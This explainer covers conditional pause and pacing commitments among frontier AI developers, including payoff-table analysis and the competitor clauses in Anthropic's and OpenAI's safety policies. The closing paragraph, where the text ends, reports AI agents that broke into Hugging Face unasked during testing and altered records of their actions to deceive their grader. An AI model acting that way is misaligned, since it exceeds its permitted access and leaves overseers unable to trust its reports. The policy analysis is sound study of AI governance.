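# Conditional commitments to pause AI development or add safeguards if rival developers do the same

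## What a conditional commitment is and the disadvantage it is meant to remove

A conditional commitment is a promise by a company or government to stop or slow its work on advanced AI, or to add safety measures, if its rivals do the same. AI companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, and states compete for the military and economic power they expect AI to bring. Each therefore has reason to fear that a rival will use any pause to pull ahead. The condition is meant to remove this disadvantage by requiring a developer to act only if its rivals do too.

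Such promises drew wide attention in 2026, as companies reported that AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. In June Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, called for a way to coordinate a slowdown or pause across companies and countries. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies later signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, an article in The Decoder, points out that they asked for the ability to brake if needed, not for a pause. In September *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out a plan with one step that Anthropic would take alone and two that need other companies and governments to cooperate.

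### Terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training takes very large amounts of computing power and produces the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Anyone who gets hold of the weights can run the model. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as filters that block requests for help with a cyberattack, security against theft of the weights, or monitoring of a model in use.

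A pause is a temporary stop to developing or deploying more capable models. Existing products can stay on sale. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, describes one way to enforce a pause. The government would require companies to spend all their computing power on running models for outside customers, which would leave none for training new models, even for internal use. Some progress would continue, because companies could stockpile data for later training and engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

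Pacing, which Amodei insists is different from pausing, means slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. Companies that pace, in his sense, keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model each firm as choosing a speed of development between zero (pausing) and one (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed between these extremes, and two firms pace when they keep their capabilities level with safety research.

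Recursive self-improvement is AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors. At the end of November 2026, Amodei thought that models could not yet do this without human intervention but might be able to "in the near future", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months may widen with time, so a developer that pauses while a rival continues has more to lose.

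### Unconditional, capability-triggered and rival-conditional promises

An unconditional commitment holds whatever rivals do and however dangerous or harmless a model turns out to be. Anthropic announced two such commitments on 30 November 2026. It had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using that model in research on making later ones more capable. Neither commitment lapses if OpenAI or Google speeds up, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes such measures as "voluntary and unilateral" actions.

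A capability-triggered commitment is a developer's promise to act once its own model reaches a stated capability. Reaching that capability is the trigger, the event or finding that brings the commitment into force. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, Holden Karnofsky calls such promises "if-then commitments", a term he credits to another paper. Under one, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them.

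Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "tripwire" is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, and well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. Karnofsky had in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and he suggested that a chance above 10 percent would count as substantial. Once a model has this capability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, it would have to pause development when tests showed that a model was close to the tripwire. Karnofsky recommended leaving a margin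 because no test can fully rule out that a model already has the capability.

Until that point, the promise requires little of the developer beyond testing. Karnofsky saw this as an attraction because people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who think they will never arrive can agree on the same text. However, the condition does not depend on what competitors do, so the developer is just as bound by the promise if they ignore it.

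A rival-conditional commitment binds more or less strictly depending on what other developers or states do. A tightening clause obliges a developer to do more when its rivals do more, and a release clause lets it do less when they do less. The AI Futures Project suggests both for the United States. The country would cap the risk that its AI companies may take, respond in kind if China adopted similar regulation, and relax the cap if China accelerated.

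A policy can require safeguards once a developer's own model reaches a certain capability, but let the developer drop them depending on what rivals are building. Karnofsky worried that responsible developers would keep their if-then commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead. He proposed an "escape clause" for early voluntary policies that would let a developer stop adhering once a rival that did not adhere came close to building more capable models.

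Writers on AI governance use the word "conditional" both for promises that depend on danger and for promises that depend on what others do, which makes proposals easy to confuse. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee models above a computing-power threshold and could halt their development if the risks were unacceptable. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal of May 2026, describes a "conditional pledge mechanism" for individual researchers, whose pledges depend on other researchers joining. *Coordinated Pausing* combines the two conditions. A developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the other developers pause related work once they are notified.

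Only a condition about rivals keeps a developer from having to pause while others continue. If every rival races ahead, a rival-conditional commitment no longer obliges the developer to hold back. A capability-triggered commitment without an escape clause still applies, so once its trigger is met, the developer must pause just as it would under an unconditional promise.

### Why a developer that pauses alone loses

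Anthropic's June proposal warned that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). The loss is partly commercial, but it also affects safety. *Anthropic urges a way to pause AI development as risks grow* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by WTOP News, gives the company's warning that an uncoordinated slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up. If they did, the careful developer would have given up its position, and less careful developers would have the most capable models.

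Axios called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma" in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known puzzle in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the table, two developers, A and B, each choose to pause or to race. The numbers are illustrative and cover everything a developer cares about, including its profits and its own safety, with higher numbers being better.

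| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If both developers pause, both gain time to make their models safer and neither falls behind, so each gets 3. If both race, they keep their relative positions but run a serious risk of disaster, so each gets 1. If only one races, it takes the lead and gets 4, while the one that paused gets 0 because it loses its market and remains exposed to whatever its rival builds.

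If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. Both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

An unconditional promise to pause does not help A. If A promises to pause whatever B does, and B believes it, B gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. B therefore races, and A gets 0. That leaves A worse off by 1, and B better off by 3, than if both had raced.

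On this reasoning, developers that act alone should make only commitments that would not put them far behind their rivals. Anthropic's 14-day wait is consistent with that. In a single essay, Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days but committed Anthropic to only 14. He also presented the shorter wait as an experiment that Anthropic might extend, so competition may not be the whole explanation. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) likened the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

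### What a promise to match changes

Now suppose A instead promises to pause if and only if B pauses. Assume that the promise binds A and that A always sees correctly what B is doing. If B pauses, A pauses too, and B gets 3. If B races, A races too, and B gets 1. B can no longer get 4 by racing while A pauses. B prefers 3 to 1, so it pauses, A does too, and both get 3.

B pauses because A has promised to match B's choice. B need not make a promise of its own or feel any goodwill towards A. One matching promise is therefore enough for two developers to pause, but if both make one, each may wait for the other to move first.

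The payoff from racing alone also has no effect on B's decision. Even if it were 40 instead of 4, as it might be if the winner of an AI race gained lasting dominance, B would still be choosing between 3 and 1. B's decision depends only on whether it prefers a joint pause to a joint race.

The promise must be binding because A is now the one tempted to race. Once B has paused, A gets 3 by keeping its word and 4 by breaking it. With the larger prize, keeping its word would mean giving up 37. If B expects A to break the promise, B expects 0 from pausing, so it races instead and both get 1. A therefore needs something that makes breaking the promise impossible or worse for A than keeping it, such as a law, a contract with heavy penalties or an outside body with the power to stop its training runs. A has no reason to break the other half of the promise, that it will race if B races, because in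 this table it would then get 1 by racing and 0 by pausing.

In practice developers can revise their choices, which softens the requirement somewhat. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can change its speed at any moment. If A breaks its word, B can start racing again, so A has an advantage only for a while before facing the race both wanted to avoid. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of future racing can give firms a reason to hold back now, even without an outside enforcer. How much this threat helps depends on how quickly B notices the breach, and in the model restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time.

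A must also be able to see what B does. Otherwise it has to guess, and a wrong guess means it either pauses alone or breaks its promise. The chance of such errors changes the payoffs for both sides. Anthropic acknowledged in its June proposal that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The result of 3 each assumes perfect observation, and real observation will be imperfect.

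Another objection is that promises of this kind require nothing of the company that makes them. The critical blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, called Anthropic's June position "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. The table partly supports this objection. If B ignores the offer, both developers race and A gets 1, the same as if it had made no offer, so an offer alone is weak evidence of A's intentions. A company gives better evidence by accepting in advance the penalties and inspections that would enforce its promise if a rival agreed.

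### Where the table gives the wrong answer

All of this depends on the order of the four payoffs, and people who study AI competition disagree about that order.

Some developers may think that racing is bad for them even if they win, because a disaster caused by their own model would ruin them too. That lowers their payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2. A now does better by pausing if B pauses (3 against 2), but still does better by racing if B races (1 against 0). Joint pausing and joint racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Neither gains by breaking a joint pause, so neither has to be bound to it. Each needs only assurance, meaning a good reason to believe that the other has stopped.

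*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, finds this case in a model of two states, one of them ahead. Each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. The model gives two thresholds for each state: how harmful a loss of control over AI must be before it would pause if the other paused, and how harmful before it would pause even if the other raced. When the feared harm is low, both race. The prisoner's dilemma falls in this region, which is largest when the two states are nearly level. When the feared harm is greater, both would pause if they trusted each other, and when it is great enough, each would pause whatever the other did. A joint pause is easier to sustain when winning the race brings a smaller advantage.

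Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar division by another route. With a low risk of disaster the only equilibrium, a pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone, is for both to race. In a middle range racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the assurance case. With a high risk only pacing survives. Their model also gives an exact condition for when two firms that start level with safety research do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together:

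*h* ≥ (1 − *g*) × *k*

Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and *k* is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. The right-hand side is the growth they give up by slowing to the speed of safety research. On the left, *h* is the risk of disaster from racing, expressed as a constant rate. For example, if racing made profits grow by 20 percent a year and safety research moved at half of top speed, both firms would be better off pacing once the risk passed 10 percent a year. A developer that puts the risk at 2 percent would see no dilemma, because by its estimate both firms do better by racing.

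In the opposite case, which game theorists call Deadlock, both players prefer a joint race to a joint pause. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game of this type in each round. A player who develops unsafely against a safe rival earns 2.4 and the rival 0.6; two unsafe players earn 2 each, and two safe players only 1. A promise to match would fail in a single round, because the other player would earn 1 if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. But the danger builds up over the whole race. Two players who stay safe throughout can expect 59 each, and two who stay unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. A player who puts the risk at 5 percent expects about 65 from a joint race and turns down the offer to match, while one who puts it at 20 percent expects about 54 and accepts. The two options are worth the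 same at a risk of roughly 13 percent. Two developers could therefore agree on every commercial fact and still respond differently to the same offer because they disagree about the danger.

A developer may also refuse because it expects to win outright. If a joint race is worth 3.5 to it instead of 1, and still 1 to its rival, it does better by racing than by accepting a joint pause worth 3. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, found that when the rewards for technological pre-eminence are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them lies within certain limits. Under the pact in their model, the two sides make different commitments. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries.

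The laggard can also be the obstacle. In one case that Roussel and colleagues identify, the leader fears a catastrophe and is far enough ahead to pause even while the laggard races, so the laggard uses the pause to close the gap. The leader could still promise to match the laggard's choice, and the laggard might well prefer a joint pause to a race it would probably lose. But the threat in that promise is hard to make, because the leader would have to bind itself to race if the laggard did, when it would rather stay paused.

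The value of a joint pause is open to dispute. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if capabilities are already ahead of safety research when a pause begins, the risk continues until the research catches up. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time, but that an extra year or two would be far more useful now. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want to lose the technology's benefits or let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. A developer with his views could refuse to promise to match a halt but agree to match a slower pace.

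## Clauses in company safety policies that depend on competitors

Frontier developers publish safety policies that set out how they test their models and which safeguards they will use. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both contain conditions about competitors. Anthropic promises to do more in certain situations where its rivals are careful or far behind, while OpenAI reserves the right to do less when a rival is careless. Neither policy commits the company to pause if and only if a rival does.

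### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, effective 8 July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It covers three scenarios.

| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic must have | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a "highly capable" model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
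| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | To reduce risk overall at least as much as they do, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it can do so |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

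The appendix does not define "clear" or "strong" evidence. Anthropic judges for itself whether it has enough evidence, and it warns that in many cases it will not have enough.

A model counts as highly capable only if it passes Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. One way to pass is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, in which one year brings as much progress as two years did before, automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend points to further acceleration. In July Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress does not meet this second test, even if progress would be far slower without AI. AI systems could therefore do a large share of a company's research before either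 of the first two scenarios applied. General upleveling has no such threshold and can apply to today's models.

When Anthropic is in the lead, its obligation to delay ends more easily than it begins. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it may stop once it no longer believes its lead is significant. This works much like a release clause, except that a rival's progress releases Anthropic whether or not the rival is careless.

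The same scenario would apply if Anthropic was about to build a highly capable model and had clear evidence that every rival had paused before building one. Anthropic would have to delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk, but it could then continue while its rivals remained paused. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to pause if others did, but the policy does not commit it to doing so.

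Anthropic has a clause that requires it to match its competitors' safety measures when those are strong, but the clause applies only if all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong argument for safety. If three rivals have such models and one cannot make that argument, the clause does not require Anthropic to match the other two. If there were four relevant rivals and each independently had an 80 percent chance of being able to make the argument, the chance that all four could would be only about 41 percent. The clause also delays Anthropic's development only if its own safeguards are worse than its rivals'.

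### A close rival with weak safeguards

Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model, and a rival a few months behind has weak safeguards. The first scenario does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because the rival cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. A third company might have a useful safeguard that Anthropic could easily copy, but Anthropic does not promise to delay while it does so. Anthropic has therefore not committed to delay in the situation that people worried about an AI race fear most.

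Anthropic also doesn't have to delay when it cannot tell what the rival is doing. The condition fails if, for example, Anthropic suspects that the rival is a year behind but lacks clear evidence, or thinks that the rival's safeguards are probably good but lacks strong evidence. Under a simple promise to match, a developer may race only if its rival races, but Anthropic's clauses let it continue whenever it is unsure.

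Anthropic writes in its safety policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, even in cases that the policy's appendix does not cover. It added this statement in version 3.1, in April 2026, and described that version's changes as mostly clarifications. The statement commits Anthropic only to seriously considering a pause, so a rival could not rely on one happening.

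Anthropic must also explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, published every three to six months, that assesses the dangers its models pose and whether the models' benefits justify them. If it decides that the risk from AI across the industry is high, but goes ahead partly because rivals pose much of that risk anyway, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints some of the directors, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to go ahead quietly but do not prevent it from going ahead.

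### From a promise to pause to a promise to match

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was much closer to a capability-triggered commitment. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), groups of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not implement the safeguards required for the next level.

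Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the first version of the policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and press the United States government to regulate.

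In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company had previously committed to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. Anthropic argued that the risk that matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. If a responsible developer paused alone, it said, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

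Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, say the third version of Anthropic's safety policy changed the starting point. Under the second version, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Under the third, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

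The 2024 and 2026 versions of Anthropic's policy often lead to similar results when Anthropic knows exactly what its rivals are doing. If a close rival is careless, the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards, and the 2026 version does not require it to raise them. The versions differ most when evidence is poor. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic's own requirements stayed in force if it could not establish that a rival lacked equivalent safeguards. The 2026 requirement to match rivals' safeguards takes effect only if Anthropic can establish that those safeguards are strong. Uncertainty is likely to be common, since developers keep much of their safety work and many of their newest models private.

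After the change, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, whatever its rivals do. These include filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons and controls to prevent theft of the weights. Anthropic now only recommends that the industry adopt the stronger security it once expected to need against state-backed thieves.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

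Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer proposed escape clauses for voluntary policies, led the work on version 3.0. He argues that the old policy committed Anthropic to safeguards chosen before anyone knew whether they were achievable. He thinks that protecting model weights from the best-resourced states within a couple of years would have meant pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it so much that the effect was the same. In his view, a company doing this alone would give its rivals a chance to get ahead and persuade few governments that the danger was real.

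He also believes that the old policy distorted risk assessment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to accept very burdensome safeguards or even stop, so its staff had a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Williams and Freund accept that this was a real problem. A release clause does not solve it and can create another, because a company that wants to use the clause has a reason to argue that its own contribution to the danger is small.

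Karnofsky sees the clauses about competitors as a signal of what Anthropic intends, and thinks coordination between companies would need a different mechanism. He opposes a stricter version, in which Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence that rivals were going ahead, because Anthropic often cannot know what safeguards rivals have or what their unreleased models can do. Such a promise could force Anthropic into a costly pause that nobody thought wise.

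In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on, after benefiting from their belief that it would stop. He argues that breaking a promise should have consequences even when it is the right decision, and that this breach makes future trust harder, both between AI companies and between companies and governments. He does not ask Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would, and he thanks it for announcing the change before it needed to use it.

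The dispute is partly about what Anthropic had led people to believe. The release clause supports Anthropic's defenders, since anyone who read the second version closely could see that the safeguards depended on rivals. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic presented the clause as something for emergencies and never said that it would hold back only if everyone else did. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". That account rests largely on private conversations, but Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had also publicly told a critic that the conditions under which the company committed to pausing were "very clear". Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were and had not claimed that Anthropic would never move them.

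Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, supports the new policy but concedes much of Mowshowitz's point. He wrote that the policy's first version and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as far firmer than they proved to be, and that doing so showed poor judgement. Both Habryka and Thomas accept that Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original promise, had been consistent in his own position.

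Williams and Freund were at first unhappy with the new version but became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic could pause as promised and fall behind, leave the promise in place and rely on the release clause when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they think less was lost than the headlines suggested. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because a company that breaks a public promise to pause attracts far more scrutiny than one that publishes a report admitting that the risk is high. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

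For a rival deciding whether to rely on Anthropic, the episode matters more than the exact wording of the new clauses. Anthropic's board can change the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as long as the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in February that if all its competitors were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, "we are committed to doing as well or better". Mowshowitz responds that Anthropic should now speak of what it intends. He exaggerates when he concludes that only statements of intent remain, because a company that publishes a rule faces some consequences for breaking it. But the events of February suggest that Anthropic will accept those consequences if it thinks the rule has become harmful.

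### OpenAI's release clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets requirements based on the capabilities of OpenAI's own models and allows the company to lower them because of what a rival does, a structure that Anthropic abandoned. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability in any of these areas needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create an unprecedented kind of threat, also needs them during development. OpenAI promises to halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

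The release clause applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the world is then already more dangerous, which limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. It may lower its requirements in the area concerned, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
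- It judges that lowering its requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was among the parts of OpenAI's new framework that drew criticism. News reports and OpenAI's announcement described the clause as a response to a rival that "releases" a dangerous system, but under the framework, a rival can also trigger it by developing one.

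These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's second version. Anthropic could have acted when a rival was about to pass a threshold, while OpenAI must confirm that the rival has already gone ahead. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, a minimum Anthropic did not set. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the one about overall risk gives it wide discretion. Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has lowered its requirements, because the original level is unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

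Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from similar models that other companies have deployed. If a rival has already made a dangerous capability widely available, the group could decide that a new OpenAI model adds little to the danger and recommend deploying it with weaker safeguards than it would otherwise want. The four conditions apply to adjustments of OpenAI's requirements, so OpenAI might not have to acknowledge such a decision publicly. But it promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which may reveal these decisions.

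In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that another forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. This form of training rewards a model for good results. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and moved work on Astra to more secure systems. It did not make any of these steps conditional on rivals' actions. It slowed down because of its own models, as it would under a capability-triggered commitment, and competition did not prevent this brief slowdown.

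Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was already rewriting them. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, where the link to the framework still led to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains, tests and monitors models from research to deployment. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the framework by the end of that month, so the release clause of April 2025 seems to be the latest published wording.

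In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. As a typical trigger, it suggested a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within the next two years. This is an extreme tightening clause, since a careful rival's lead would oblige OpenAI to give up the race. It would remove the pressure on the leader to cut corners, which neither OpenAI's release clause nor Anthropic's appendix does. However, OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor shared its values and was likely to succeed when OpenAI had the most to lose by saying so.

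### When every developer has a clause

If every developer has a release clause, each might use another's lower safety standards as a reason to lower its own. Whether this happens depends on the conditions in the clauses.

In a simple example, developers A, B and C each start with safeguards that score 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each has a release clause like OpenAI's. If they judge each other correctly, the first to lower its safeguards must break its own policy, because it has no careless rival to justify the change.

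Suppose C does so and releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. A and B may now lower their safeguards too, but each must stay above C, so they stop at 4. C then has no excuse to go lower, because both rivals are more careful. The industry is much less safe than before, but the decline ends there. Without the requirement to stay above the careless rival, A could drop to 2, B could point to A and drop to 1, and nothing in the clauses would prevent further cuts.

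Even if each developer must keep stronger safeguards than its rival, errors can restart the decline. Suppose developers A and B both have safeguards at level 8, but each underestimates the other's by 3 points because it cannot see all of them. A sees B at 5 and falls to 6. B then sees A at 3 and falls to 4, so A sees B at 1 and falls to 2. Each believes throughout that it is the more careful one. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is meant to prevent this, and a developer can protect itself by showing rivals more of its safeguards.

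Another weakness is that each developer considers only its own effect on the total risk. If four developers each add half a percentage point to the yearly risk of a disaster, each might call its own contribution too small to matter, even though together they add two points.

A release clause can also discourage developers from being the first to drop their safeguards, because C gains less by dropping its own if it expects A and B to follow. But OpenAI says only that it "could" adjust its requirements, and it would have to remain more careful than C. These conditions limit how far safeguards can decline, but they also weaken the deterrent, because C can expect to keep some of its advantage.

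Developers can also lower their standards by rewriting their policies, without invoking a clause about competitors. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that some of these companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

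Suppose instead that every developer has Anthropic's clause about competitors with strong safety measures, that all are about equally advanced, and that all start with weak safeguards. With two developers, the first to adopt strong safeguards obliges the second to match them or delay. With three developers, A, B and C, A's decision obliges neither of the others, because each can cite the other's weak safeguards. B must also adopt strong safeguards voluntarily before the clause obliges C to act. However many developers there are, the clause binds only the last one, after all the others have voluntarily adopted strong safeguards.

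General upleveling avoids this problem because one careful competitor is enough to trigger it. A new filter that cuts risk and costs little could spread from company to company this way. A safeguard that required months of delay probably would not, since each company would only have to try to match it and could keep developing its models in the meantime.

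## Public offers to slow down if others do

People inside and outside Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly raised the idea of pausing if rivals do, though neither company promises this in its safety policy. In 2025 protesters on hunger strike demanded that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, state publicly that he would halt if all other developers did. By saying so, Hassabis would have told rivals that Google DeepMind was not preventing a pause, and the company would not have had to stop anything until all of them had agreed.

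### The June proposal and the July letter

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026) describes how much of the company's research and engineering its models already do. The Irish Times reported in *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) that the company thought the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI development. This would give society, and research on making AI systems behave as intended, time to keep up.

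Anthropic's condition was that "multiple well-resourced labs" at the frontier agree, a phrase that doesn't specify which companies or how many. The parties would also need rules on what would start or end a pause and who would oversee it. Anthropic's own commitments were more modest. Its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would study and help build the systems a slowdown requires, and the company would hold discussions with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI firms. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* found the proposal short on specifics, though Anthropic cited arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model.

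Anthropic had test results it could have used to set a trigger for a pause. In one test, it took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model of November 2025 suggested a better step than the researcher's 51 percent of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. These results overstate the models' ability relative to researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the human did badly. Even so, a company could have named a score on a test of this kind to tell rivals when it would ask for a pause.

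The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed at the end of July. Its signatories worked for frontier companies but could not commit them to anything. The meaning of "pacing" was also open to interpretation. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who criticised Anthropic's change of policy, collected reactions to the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He quotes Daniel Eth, who writes on AI safety and compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes. Eth took pacing to mean not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, or at least not one that nobody could turn off. Another commenter sympathised but had "no idea" how to measure the speed limit.

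Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, made a similar complaint in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion. He argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred pacing to pausing. An offer to slow down if a rival does needs an agreed measure of speed before either side can tell whether the other has met the condition. Both sides could recognise a halt in training without such a measure, at least in principle.

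### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses that followed it

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws, a swarm of its agents (AI systems that act on their own) coordinated through a shared software repository and broke into Hugging Face, though no one had asked them to. They also altered the records of what they had done to try to deceive the program grading them.

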